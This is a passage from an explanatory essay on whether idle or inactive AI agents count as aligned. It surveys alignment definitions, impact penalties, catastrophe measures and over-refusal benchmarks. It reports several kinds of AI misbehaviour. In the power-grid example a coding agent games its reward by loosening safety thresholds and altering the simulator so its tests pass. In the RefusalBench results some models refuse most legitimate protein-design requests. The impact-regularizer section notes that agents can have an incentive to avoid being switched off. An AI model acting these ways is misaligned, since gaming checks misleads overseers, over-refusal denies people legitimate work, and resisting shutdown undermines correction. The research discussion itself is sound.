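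Christiano accepts that the question may not make sense for something too simple to recognise or communicate with its operator. A rock does nothing, but nobody would ask whether it is trying to help. A program that always outputs the no-op, and has no model of the world or reward to optimise, is more like the rock than like either asteroid system.

### What the agent's presence changes

Impact alignment concerns an agent's effects, regardless of what it is trying to do, but its two definitions differ on whether an idle agent qualifies. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, calls an agent impact aligned if it takes no actions that we would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. By this definition, a rock and the reserve robot are both aligned. TurnTrout's stricter definition requires that deploying the AI makes good things happen.

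Hubinger uses this definition to build others. An agent is intent aligned if the optimal policy for the objective inferred from its behaviour is impact aligned. A training objective is "outer aligned" if every model that performs optimally on it is intent aligned. In the reserve, the inaction reward meets each of these definitions. If a no-op can never count as a bad action, the same reward meets them in every environment, including the asteroid system. The reward function that TurnTrout calls unaligned would then be outer aligned.

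Whether the asteroid system meets the definition therefore depends on whether its no-op counts as an action. In a Markov decision process it does, since the agent selects the no-op from the same list as the launch command, and most people would judge that selection catastrophic with an asteroid on its way. In ordinary speech the system did nothing, so there was no action to judge. Hubinger's wording doesn't specify which sense applies. A reviewer of the post called this definition more or less clear but wanted mathematical notation for the whole set of definitions, and to write it Hubinger would have had to choose whether a no-op is an action.

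TurnTrout defines impact alignment in a way that avoids this problem, by comparing outcomes instead of judging actions. The definition compares how well people could achieve a given goal with the AI turned on and with it left off, assuming they do their best in each case. The AI is impact aligned with that goal if turning it on leaves people strictly better off, and non-obstructive if turning it on leaves them no worse off. Because designers don't know exactly what people want, TurnTrout suggests checking non-obstruction for a wide set of goals. A pocket calculator obstructs none of these goals, while a program that turns every future into paperclips obstructs almost all of them.

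An idle agent seems at first to meet the second condition but fail the first, because turning it on changes nothing. On this reading, the reserve robot is not impact aligned, even though the wardens have no complaint, because the birds would have nested just as well if it had stayed in its shed.

But an idle agent can be obstructive if people rely on it, as in the town that stopped looking for other protection. Suppose the town would have had a 60% chance of deflecting an asteroid by watching the sky itself, and now has a 10% chance. Turning on the system lowered the town's chance of survival by 50 percentage points, even though the agent did nothing. If everyone had known that the system would never launch, they would have kept watching, and the same policy would have been non-obstructive.

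An idle agent that leaves people's prospects untouched may still disobey them. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse non-obstruction alongside corrigibility, which they describe as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. The idle agent exerts no influence, but the only instruction it follows is to do nothing, so it would ignore even an order to turn itself off.

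| Definition | Idle asteroid system | Reserve robot whose wardens want it to touch nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned reward function (TurnTrout) | Not aligned | Aligned |
| Exact value alignment (Brown and colleagues) | Not aligned | Aligned if touching nothing is best in every state |
| Intent alignment (Christiano) | Not aligned | Not aligned |
| Impact alignment (Hubinger) | Depends on whether a no-op is an action | Aligned |
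| Impact alignment (TurnTrout) | Not aligned | Not aligned, because it adds nothing |
| Non-obstruction | Met, unless people rely on the system | Met |

### Harmless but useless

The two versions of impact alignment reflect a disagreement about whether an agent has to be useful to count as aligned. Those who think it does argue that people build AI systems to get something done, so a definition that a rock can satisfy leaves out that purpose. Others treat usefulness as part of capability. They think "aligned" should mean that the system doesn't do bad things, and that how much good it can do is a separate engineering question.

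Treating usefulness as a matter of capability works for a rock, which can't launch an interceptor. It works less well for the idle asteroid system, which has the rocket, the telescopes and possibly an accurate forecast of the impact, but whose goal gives it no reason to use them. If alignment concerns an agent's goals, the system's uselessness is a failure of alignment.

An idle agent may still be an acceptable fallback. Suppose designers have an agent they can't fully trust. With probability p it would help, which is worth 1, and otherwise it would do damage, which is worth −L. An idle agent is worth 0. Letting the untrusted agent act has an expected value of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). If the possible damage is 99 times the benefit, the designers should choose the idle agent unless they are more than 99% sure that the untrusted one would help. For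 a photo-sorting program or a research prototype, this is a good argument for stopping whenever there is doubt.

The argument depends on setting the value of inaction to 0. If an asteroid is coming and inaction also has a value of −99, the untrusted agent is the better choice at any p above zero, because its worst outcome is no worse than doing nothing. The advice to stop when in doubt therefore assumes that stopping does little harm.

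### Free of human values, safe and useful

Some researchers have tried to make an agent safe without first working out what people want. They subtract an impact penalty from the agent's reward, in proportion to how far the agent changes the world from a reference state. In a comment on one such proposal, TurnTrout's *Towards a new impact measure*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that three aims are hard to achieve together: the measure should be objective (independent of human values), safe (ruling out every catastrophic plan), and non-trivial (still allowing the AI to do useful things).

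Shah wanted to add a requirement to TurnTrout's list for a good impact measure: that the agent be able to accomplish something. Suppose an agent's original goal is worth at most 1, inaction is worth 0, and anything other than inaction incurs a penalty of 1.01. Acting then yields at most −0.01, so the agent never acts. Shah pointed out that this constant penalty satisfies every requirement on TurnTrout's list except the one that the measure should correspond to a natural concept.

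An unusual set of values illustrates the conflict between the first two aims. If people had cared enormously about remaining better than machines at the board game Go, then AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, would have been a catastrophe. A measure that uses no information about human values can't flag AlphaGo unless it flags nearly everything. TurnTrout replied that human goals are not like this, because real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals and a lost game of Go doesn't. A measure might therefore detect catastrophes without information about anyone's values. Another participant suggested that people may have some goals that a single event could permanently defeat, such as never causing an instance of extreme suffering. TurnTrout doubted it, since a single past instance would then have permanently ruined the universe.

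TurnTrout also asked for an example of a terrible outcome with little objective impact, and complained that Shah's three-way claim seemed impossible to falsify. One commenter answered that the world could go wrong gradually, as people hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they no longer understand what is happening. Such a world need not involve more impact than one where the same systems help people through a difficult period, so a limit on impact would not distinguish between them.

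The idle agent does not fully achieve both objectivity and safety, the two of the three aims that Shah's argument seems to leave it. The constant penalty is defined without reference to human values, but someone has to decide what the no-op is. Suppose a pump must run continuously to keep a reactor cool. The pump stops if the no-op means sending no signal, but keeps running if it means leaving the last signal in place. The mathematics doesn't determine which definition to use, and a designer who chooses the second probably does so because the first would kill people.

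The idle agent is also safe only in that it never carries out a catastrophic plan, meaning one that sets out to change the world for the worse. TurnTrout distinguishes catastrophes that are bad only for someone with particular values from objective ones, which leave many kinds of agents less able to get what they want. An asteroid strike is TurnTrout's example of an objective catastrophe. If safety means that no such catastrophe happens, the idle asteroid system is not safe. It meets only the first of Shah's three aims, and only if its designer has chosen a sensible no-op.

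### Danger from other people's systems

Some researchers think that AI developers are in a position similar to the asteroid case, with other developers' systems in place of the asteroid. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a passively safe system doesn't solve the problem. He points out that a sponge is also harmless, but making one would not prevent a rival laboratory from building something that destroys the world soon afterwards. On this view, a careful developer who builds an idle AI only uses up some of the time before a careless developer catches up.

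The argument is that several developers will eventually be able to build an AI powerful enough to be catastrophic, at least one of them will build it without making it safe, and only another powerful AI that acts on the world can prevent this. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* gives a more conditional version. If people avoid the problem by not building superintelligent agents, they must keep preventing anyone from building them or eventually face the problem. If people cope with such agents but get few of their benefits, that situation may not last either if they turn out to need those benefits.

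The third step is the weakest. Unlike asteroids, developers can respond to inspections, licences and treaties. If laboratories slow down only when their rivals do, one laboratory's decision to leave a system idle may help the others slow down too. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* allows for this, because it requires only that something prevent superintelligent agents from being built, and people could do that. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about such coordination, and anyone who shares his pessimism will find his conclusion hard to avoid.

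The argument is also risky, because it gives a developer who accepts it a reason to build a powerful, active system before anyone else does, even though the safety of such a system is in doubt. If several developers reason this way, each becomes a source of the danger that the others are racing to prevent.

A middle course would be to use restricted systems for limited but valuable work. TurnTrout has suggested that a good limit on impact might make it possible to build AIs that only answer technical questions, which could then help researchers with the rest of the alignment problem. Yudkowsky objects to proposals of this type because stopping a careless developer requires dangerous abilities, so tasks easy enough to be safe won't do it. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, also by TurnTrout, includes the argument that even a full solution might not be useful, because knowing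 how to measure impact probably wouldn't help anyone work out how to give an AI the right values.

Even if all three steps hold, they concern what humanity needs and don't show that the idle agent is misaligned. We wouldn't call a calculator misaligned for failing to prevent a war. The asteroid system is different because people built it to protect them from asteroids and rely on it to do so. A developer's idle AI would be comparable only if the developer or the public had come to rely on it for protection against other AIs.

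### When a language model declines

For a language model, the nearest thing to inaction is refusing a request, which isn't a true no-op but does leave the task undone.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes a few hard constraints, which are absolute prohibitions on actions such as helping anyone create weapons that could cause mass casualties. These constraints limit what Claude does but don't oblige it to stop other people from doing the same things, so Claude can always satisfy all of them at once by refusing. But Anthropic doesn't regard refusal as automatically safe in other respects, and it considers unhelpfulness a real drawback. An idle agent can therefore meet the hard constraints, as it can Hubinger's definition, but the rest of the constitution sets a standard closer to TurnTrout's.

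OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, gives inaction a narrower role. In 2025 editions, inaction is the default when two of the highest-ranking rules conflict. This works because most of those rules are prohibitions, which a model can't break by doing nothing. If two rules required incompatible actions, inaction would break both.

Researchers usually measure how often models decline when they should help by giving them harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper about training methods, uses 962 prompts from the benchmark OR-Bench, spread over ten sensitive categories, and 214 safe prompts from another benchmark, XSTest. A language model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of prompts that receive either kind of refusal. An idle model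 would score 100%, the worst possible result. However, the test contains no requests that a model should refuse, so a model that helped with anything would get the best possible score, 0%.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse the right things, using 141 prompts about protein design in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set request the same kind of work on different proteins. One is an ordinary human protein, one comes from a dangerous pathogen, and one is in the highest risk group, which includes toxins and organisms under special US controls. The researchers gave every prompt five times to each of 19 models, with an instruction to act as a helpful computational biology research assistant. Three other language models judged the responses.

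The share of responses that were outright refusals ranged from 0.1% for one model to 94.6% for another. Two thirds of the prompts involved a pathogen or toxin, and the rest were about ordinary human proteins. Even if the model with the highest rate refused every pathogen and toxin prompt, it must also have refused at least 84% of the others, which makes it close to an idle agent in this field. A refusal can block more than one answer, because biologists now use language models to run chains of tools, and Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step ends the whole chain.

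They also scored the models on Youden's J, a standard statistic that equals the share of cases a test rightly flags minus the share it wrongly flags. A model that refuses everything scores 0 (1 − 1), as does a model that refuses nothing (0 − 0). The best model, xAI's Grok 4.20, scored 0.787 although it ranked only seventh in refusal rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest requests.

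These results call for some caution because the researchers work for a company and tested a single area of biology. People may also disagree about whether a model should refuse the riskiest prompts, since real researchers study toxins too. The refusals may not even be the models' own decisions. Of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% had the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a few standard templates rather than case-by-case reasoning. They attribute the effect more to how users access the model than to the model itself. If a separate filter blocks a request, Christiano's question about what the model was trying to do concerns the wrong component.

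Sometimes declining is the right answer, as it was for the reserve robot. *RefusalBench* (2025), an unrelated benchmark with the same name, tests this with questions to be answered from supplied documents. Its short-answer part starts with 100 questions that all the frontier models tested had answered correctly, and then alters the material. For each altered item, the model must either answer or give a specific refusal code, and the scoring counts both false refusals and missed ones. A model that always declined would never miss a refusal, but it would also refuse every question it could have answered.

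## Measuring catastrophe against a world without the agent

Whether an idle agent does harm depends on what we compare it with. A catastrophe destroys people's ability to get what they want. In the comments under the conjecture, TurnTrout equates that ability with the highest return someone could still get from the current situation. A catastrophe is then a steep fall in the best that people could achieve, whatever they actually do. While the asteroid crew can still launch the rocket by hand, an idle agent hasn't taken away their ability to save the city. They lose that ability when the launch window closes, even if the impact is still weeks away.

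Another commenter, Andrew Jacob Sauer, objected that this definition hides differences of degree. An asteroid strike is terrible by most standards, but it would also end torture, so it isn't the worst outcome by every standard people care about. An AI with an "evil" reward function could do worse by all of them. Sauer also gave an example in which relying on the yes-or-no label would lead to a bad choice. Suppose someone will very probably release an evil AI, and you have a boxed AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Sauer argued that releasing the paperclip AI is the best choice, although it turns a probable catastrophe into a nearly certain one.

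TurnTrout agreed about the example, but replied that people also call many outcomes good without thinking them all equally good. This defends the concept but doesn't supply a scale. Answering the question about idle agents requires one, because an idle photo sorter, reactor pump and asteroid system do very different amounts of damage.

### Baseline value and orthogonal value

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a scale with two fixed points. In its setup, a designer whose preferences are written as a reward function and a discount factor decides whether to deploy an agent. The model is a Markov decision process with an extra set of transition probabilities for a world in which nobody deploys the agent.

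The upper fixed point is the baseline value, V∅, which is the expected value, by the designer's preferences, of not deploying the agent, starting from the world as it stands when the agent becomes available. An agent that performs below this level does net harm but is not necessarily catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase also performs below the baseline.

The lower fixed point is the orthogonal value, V⊥, the expected value of a simple course of events unrelated to the designer's preferences. Formally, this course of events is a random sequence of states that is independent of the true reward function and whose probability distribution has the shortest description as a computer program. The actual world is related to human preferences, because people have shaped it to suit themselves and continue to do so, and because they evolved to want things it already contained, such as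 oxygen.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate orthogonal value with Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. Suppose a designer has spent a long time building a city in a world with a billion cells and 440 kinds of block. One very short program fills every cell at random, and another fills them all with air. The designer would have lost everything in either case, but would not have ended up with the world they most detest, which in this example is a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders. Orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline and far above the worst possible value.

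Their argument that all such short programs produce wastelands is informal. It also depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. They dismiss such languages as pathological, which seems reasonable, but the lower fixed point then rests partly on judgement.

With the two points in place, an agent's performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

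V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the designer's world better than an arbitrary one. The definition makes sense only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value. All the values are averages over what the designer is unsure about, including how the world works and how to write down their own preferences.

A small example has exact numbers. The world is a grid of 48 by 48 cells that wraps around at the edges, and its state is the position of a single marker. Chance picks one cell for the marker to seek and another for it to avoid. The reward in cell s is

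exp(−d₊²/2σ²) − exp(−d₋²/2σ²),

where d₊ and d₋ are the numbers of steps from s to the two special cells and σ is 5. It is close to 1 near the cell to seek, close to −1 near the cell to avoid, and about 0 far from both. Because people have already improved the world, the marker starts fairly near the good cell. If nobody deploys the agent, people keep improving it, so at each step the marker moves one cell closer with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays put.

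With γ = 0.9, a marker that never left its starting cell would yield about 4.1 on average. People's further work adds about 3.7, bringing the baseline value to about 7.8. The orthogonal value is 0 because both special cells are placed at random in the same way, which makes the average reward of any given cell zero. An agent that earns 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 1/2, and one that earns 0 or less is catastrophic to degree 1.

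### Other reference points

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually measure how far an agent falls short of the best possible policy, as Brown and colleagues do in their definition of ε-value alignment. Marklund and colleagues reject this reference point because it can't distinguish a useless agent from a harmful one. In the tidy-room example, an agent that idles from a tidy start falls 4.74 short of the best policy. If nobody else would have cleaned, the agent has done no harm, because the room would have become just as untidy without it. But if people would have kept the room spotless and the agent's presence stops them, the agent has caused the 4.74 loss.

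The worst possible value has a different flaw. A capable agent would reach it by trying to do harm, whereas most researchers worry about an agent that does harm as a by-product. Marklund and colleagues compare this second kind of agent to people who cut down a rainforest, which is a catastrophe for the animals but a much smaller one than if people had set out to torture them. In the gridworld, no policy can earn less than −10. On a scale from the baseline of 7.8 down to −10, losing everything that people had built would be only 44% of the way down.

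An agent that acts at random is another common reference point, and game-playing research often uses its score as the zero. That score can't reliably mark either end of this scale, because the damage random actions do depends on the environment. A random Minecraft player hardly changes the landscape, so its score is slightly below the baseline value. Where random actions can do serious damage, the score may be nearer the orthogonal value.

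Marklund and colleagues also tried defining catastrophe by the value that a highly competent agent would produce while pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. They dropped this definition because it assumes that such an agent would cause a catastrophe, which is what researchers are trying to find out. The agent probably would, but that depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious.

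### When optimising is worse than knowing nothing

In their earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy use a version of this abandoned reference point to argue that a capable agent with a poor objective can do worse than an agent that knows nothing. They call a policy uninformed if it contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there. They define "contemporary value" as the best expected result that any uninformed policy achieves. "Primordial value" is the best expected result from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises an uninformed reward function. They expect primordial value to be much lower, because a superintelligent robot with such a goal might rearrange the world into something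 unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that the analyst sets between the two values.

Their main theorem concerns how much a proxy reward must convey about the true reward for a perfectly informed agent to stay above the threshold. If T is the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × [T log₂(T/m) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − m))]

bits of information. Here m is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the primordial outcome's reward. The number p describes attainability. For each outcome, take the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face; p is the highest such chance for any outcome.

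Suppose T is 0.5, m is 0.01 and p is one in a million. The bracket is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits, and dividing by p gives about 2.3 million bits. A designer who supplies fewer bits gets an agent that performs below the threshold. If the threshold equals the contemporary value, the designer would do better with an agent that knew nothing.

A simplified version of the proof shows where the two factors come from. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, and that outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the proxy has to work for every group. Raising the chance that its highest-ranked outcome in a group is safe from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits, so doing this for all million groups takes at least 2.33 million bits.

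The result needs strong assumptions. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment, and both the proxy and the true reward depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent reaches them. Whether an outcome is attainable must be independent of how good it is. The rewards of different outcomes must also be independent draws from one distribution, so the fact that one blackout is bad is no evidence that a nearly identical one is bad too. In a second theorem, Marklund and colleagues allow clusters of outcomes to share a reward, but rewards remain independent across clusters. They argue that a proxy could still have to cover millions or billions of clusters.

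2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, the size of a short novel in plain text. Lowering m from 0.01 to one in a million raises the requirement only to about 9 million bits, because the requirement depends on the logarithm of m. Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is prohibitive because describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes. The theorem proves that the requirement exists under its assumptions, but the claim that no designer could meet it rests on these rough estimates.

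The result also does not make inaction the best choice. The same paper proves that a designer with very few bits available can still beat the contemporary value by using a suitable proxy and limiting how hard the agent optimises it, provided that some of the best uninformed policies perform better than others in the real environment. Developers already do something similar when they stop training early or keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself.

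### What happens at zero optimisation

Two other models of misspecified objectives compare the optimising agent with no optimisation, and they make different assumptions about how the world changes without the agent.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by several attributes that people value and that compete for limited resources. A robot is given a proxy that includes only some of them. In their example, a website's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If a robot maximises only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, those two each reach about 7.1 and the others fall to zero, for a total of about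 14.1. Any site that started with a higher total ends up worse off. More generally, they prove that under certain conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives utility below any given level.

In this model, the comparison point is the initial state. Switching the robot off at the start keeps the world in that state, because people can change the world only through the robot and nothing decays by itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot might behave in the worst way its proxy permits, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately, for a gain of zero. They call the result unsatisfying and unsurprising. It also doesn't show that inaction is safe against outside threats such as asteroids, because nothing in the model can go wrong while the robot is off.

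Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, start instead from a probability distribution over states of the world. An agent with no optimising power leaves that distribution unchanged, and a more powerful one shifts probability towards states it values. They also use the term "η-catastrophic", but their η is an absolute level of human value. An agent's goal is η-catastrophic if it pushes the world's human value down to η or below as the agent's power grows without limit. A smaller η is therefore worse, whereas for Marklund and colleagues a larger η is worse.

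In their railway example, an agent controls two switches at a junction where two trains are arriving. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes the trains crash. The agent assigns the same values, except that it values the crash at 1. In Cross and colleagues' formula for one kind of optimiser, the starting probability of each setting is multiplied by e raised to the power of k times the agent's value for that setting, where k is the agent's optimising power. If all four settings are equally likely at the start, the expected human value is as follows.

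| Optimising power k | Agent with human values | Agent that rates the crash highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Without limit | 0.90 | 0 |

An agent with no power is safer than a powerful one with the wrong goal, but the trains still have a 25% chance of crashing, because nobody else sets the switches. Whether zero optimisation is harmless depends on the starting distribution. Cross and colleagues prove only that catastrophic proxies like this one exist, and they say their results don't show how likely training is to produce one.

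### The idle agent at the power company

In their earlier paper, Marklund and colleagues discuss an idle agent, using the example of a power company whose coding agent develops and maintains the software for its electricity grid. They point out that if the agent does nothing, the company keeps the value of the grid as people already run it. Random behaviour would probably cause only minor disruptions, since even getting a code change accepted takes skill.

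A capable agent with a poor proxy is more dangerous. Suppose the company rewards it for fewer outages and for code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce the number of outages, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes increase its reward but also raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

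The idle agent is harmless here because the company's staff still run the grid. Suppose the company instead dismisses its operators and gives the agent their job of matching supply to demand from minute to minute. The same agent, with the same policy and reward function, would then cause a blackout by doing nothing.

The formal definition in the earlier paper doesn't reflect this change. Always doing nothing is an uninformed policy because it uses no information. If no other uninformed policy runs the grid better, idling achieves the contemporary value by definition. The catastrophe threshold is never above that value, so the idle agent counts as safe during the blackout. The later definition avoids this problem because it gives the world without the agent its own transition probabilities, and in that world the operators may still be working.

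### When idling is catastrophic

Let V₀ be the value, by the designer's preferences, of a world in which people deploy the agent and it always idles. Putting V₀ into the later definition and rearranging gives the condition

V∅ − V₀ ≥ η(V∅ − V⊥).

Idling is catastrophic to degree η exactly when the loss from idling is at least η times the gap between baseline value and orthogonal value. If the idle agent leaves the world as it would have been without the agent, the loss is zero and idling isn't catastrophic to any degree above zero. If the agent occupies a role that something else would have filled, the loss can be as large as the value of that role.

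Marklund and colleagues' figures imply what an idle agent would earn in their gridworld, though they don't calculate it. After deployment, the marker moves only when the agent moves it, so an agent that always stays keeps the marker in its starting cell and earns about 4.1. The loss is 3.7 out of a gap of 7.8, so idling is catastrophic to degree 0.47. The whole loss is progress that people would have made without the agent, since nothing has got worse since it arrived. The scale counts this missed progress in the same way as the destruction of something people already had. If people would have made no further progress, the baseline value would also be 4.1 and the idle agent would cause no loss.

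The condition also applies to the town that stopped watching the sky, whose chance of deflecting the asteroid fell from 60% to 10%. If we measure value by that chance and set the orthogonal value to 0, the degree is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. No earlier machine had filled the post, but the townspeople would have filled it themselves.

The degree of catastrophe depends on how much of the world the designer includes in the model. If the model contains a thousand similar towns and only this one is affected, the degree falls to about 0.0008, although the people of the town are no better off. A degree of catastrophe therefore means little without a statement of which people and places the model includes.

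The degree of catastrophe also depends on timing, because the definition uses expected values. Suppose an old system would certainly deflect any asteroid, an idle replacement deflects none, and an impact would reduce the value of the world to the orthogonal value. The degree of catastrophe then equals the probability that an asteroid is coming. That might be one in a million in an ordinary year, but it is close to 1 once astronomers confirm an asteroid on a collision course, even though the agent behaves exactly as before. This fits Pattern's remark about a shutdown at a critical time. A limitation of the scale is that it gives a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything the same degree as the certain loss of a millionth of everything.

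### Before or after the predecessor

If an idle agent replaces a working system, the result depends on whether the world without the agent still contains that system. Suppose a city is worth 100 while its old asteroid defence works. Without any defence, an asteroid has a 60% chance of hitting the city and reducing its value to 0, so the city is worth 40 on average. It is also worth 40 with an idle replacement, so the orthogonal value is 0 if the world without the agent has no defence.

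| World without the agent | Baseline value | Loss from idling | Degree of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old system would have kept working | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| The old system had an even chance of failing before it was needed | 70 | 30 | 0.43 |
| The old system was already gone | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Marklund and colleagues start the baseline from the state of the world when the agent becomes available. The old system is usually still running then, so the baseline includes it. But suppose the operators scrap the old system on Monday and consider the new agent on Tuesday. By Tuesday the baseline value has fallen to 40, so deploying an idle agent appears to cause no loss.

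A better baseline is what would have happened if the operators had dropped the whole plan. If they scrapped the old system to make room for the new agent, both steps were part of one decision, so the baseline is 100, the value with the old system still running. If the old system had broken down for unrelated reasons, the baseline is 40, the value without it, and the idle agent didn't cause the difference. The baseline is also 40 when the operators are deciding whether to switch off an idle agent that has been in place for years, because by then they can't bring the old system back and the city loses nothing if they turn the agent off.

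The same issue arises when a single machine's reward function is replaced. Once the asteroid system has the inaction reward, "the world without the agent" could mean a world in which the machine is off, or one in which it still runs with its old reward. The idle agent does no harm compared with a machine that is off, which fits TurnTrout's description of the inaction reward as non-catastrophic. But it leaves the city undefended compared with a machine that kept its old reward, which is the loss Pattern had in mind. The second comparison is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to replace the reward, because the machine would otherwise keep the old one.

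A baseline that moves forward with every replacement can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose each new system preserves 90% of the value that its predecessor did, and the orthogonal value is 0. Each replacement is then catastrophic to degree 0.1 relative to its immediate predecessor, but after seven replacements the city has lost 52% of the value the original system preserved.

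## Penalties that use inaction as the reference point

Several safety proposals include a comparison with an inaction baseline in the agent's own reward, instead of using it only to evaluate outcomes.

These are the impact penalties mentioned earlier, which spare a designer from having to list everything a robot should leave alone. In the form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) study in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent's reward at each step is

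r − λ · d(s, s′).

Here r is the task reward, s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is a reference state, d measures how far apart the two states are, and λ is the weight on that distance. Suppose one robot has to cross a room with a vase in its way, and another has to make an omelette. With a suitable λ, the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the value of the few seconds saved, so the first robot goes around the vase. The penalty for breaking eggs is smaller than the reward for the omelette, so the second robot makes the omelette, which a strict ban on irreversible changes would have prevented.

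### Choosing the reference state

The simplest reference point is the starting state. An agent penalized for differences from that state can lower its penalty by preventing changes that other things would cause, like the agent that locked the door to keep a room tidy. Researchers call this interference.

The initial-inaction reference is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. A penalty for deviating from this state excludes changes that would have happened anyway, but includes the agent's own useful effects for as long as they last. The agent can therefore gain by finishing the task, collecting the reward and then undoing what it did, which is called offsetting.

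The stepwise-inaction reference is the state that would have followed if the agent had chosen the no-op instead of its latest action. The penalty counts each effect once, when the agent causes it, so undoing the effect later doesn't reduce the total. Some effects take time to appear, as when the agent puts a vase on a moving belt and the vase falls off two steps later. To detect these, the designer simulates further steps of inaction from both the actual state and the reference state and compares the results.

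Krakovna and colleagues tested the three reference points in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The researchers scored behaviour from 0 (bad) to 1 (desired) and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

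The distance measure also varied. Relative reachability is the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. Attainable utility is the average change in how well the agent could pursue each of a set of goals. The table gives the results for these two measures.

| Reference state | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent takes the customer's sushi (score 0) | The agent saves the vase and leaves it alone |
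| Initial inaction | Close to the best score | In most versions, the agent saves the vase and then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Close to the best score | The agent saves the vase and leaves it alone |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, so a penalty with a badly chosen reference point was worse than no penalty. For each version, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that best matched the designer's true preferences. Real designers can't do this, so the successes somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. The failures are stronger evidence, because none of the eight weights prevented them.

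A third measure, unreachability, is how hard it is to get back to the reference state. With the starting state as reference, it didn't lead the agent to take the sushi, but only because the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did, since the agent could never return to the starting state. For the same reason, the agent failed in a world where it has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, drew no larger penalty than pushing it aside, so the agent took the shorter route, which left the box in the corner.

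The stepwise reference did best overall, but it also removes the incentive for useful kinds of offsetting. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. Once the door is open, the reference includes an open door, so the agent has no reason to close it on the way out.

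In another, more dangerous example of Vika's, an agent accelerates along a straight road towards a red light and a pedestrian, and the car then keeps its speed unless the agent brakes. In the simulation of inaction after accelerating, the car kills the pedestrian, so the agent is penalized when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. By the time the car nears the light, the no-op leads to hitting the pedestrian, so doing so adds no penalty, while braking probably would. The initial-inaction reference compares the outcome with that of a car that never set off, so the agent has a reason to stop.

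Vika prefers to use initial inaction as the reference point and let the task reward prevent harmful offsetting, for example by rewarding the agent for every step in which the vase is intact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also make it ignore harm in the states it is rewarded for maintaining. Second, many tasks have no distinct finished state. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to avoid being switched off, like the agent rewarded for every idle step.

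### Attainable utility preservation

The best-known penalty with a stepwise reference is attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). It starts from the observation that a robot that breaks expensive factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one its designers should have given it. If it preserves its ability to pursue many goals, its designers can still correct its reward function and get what they wanted.

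The designer therefore supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value the agent could get under the i-th of these if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The penalty adds up the changes relative to the no-op:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|.

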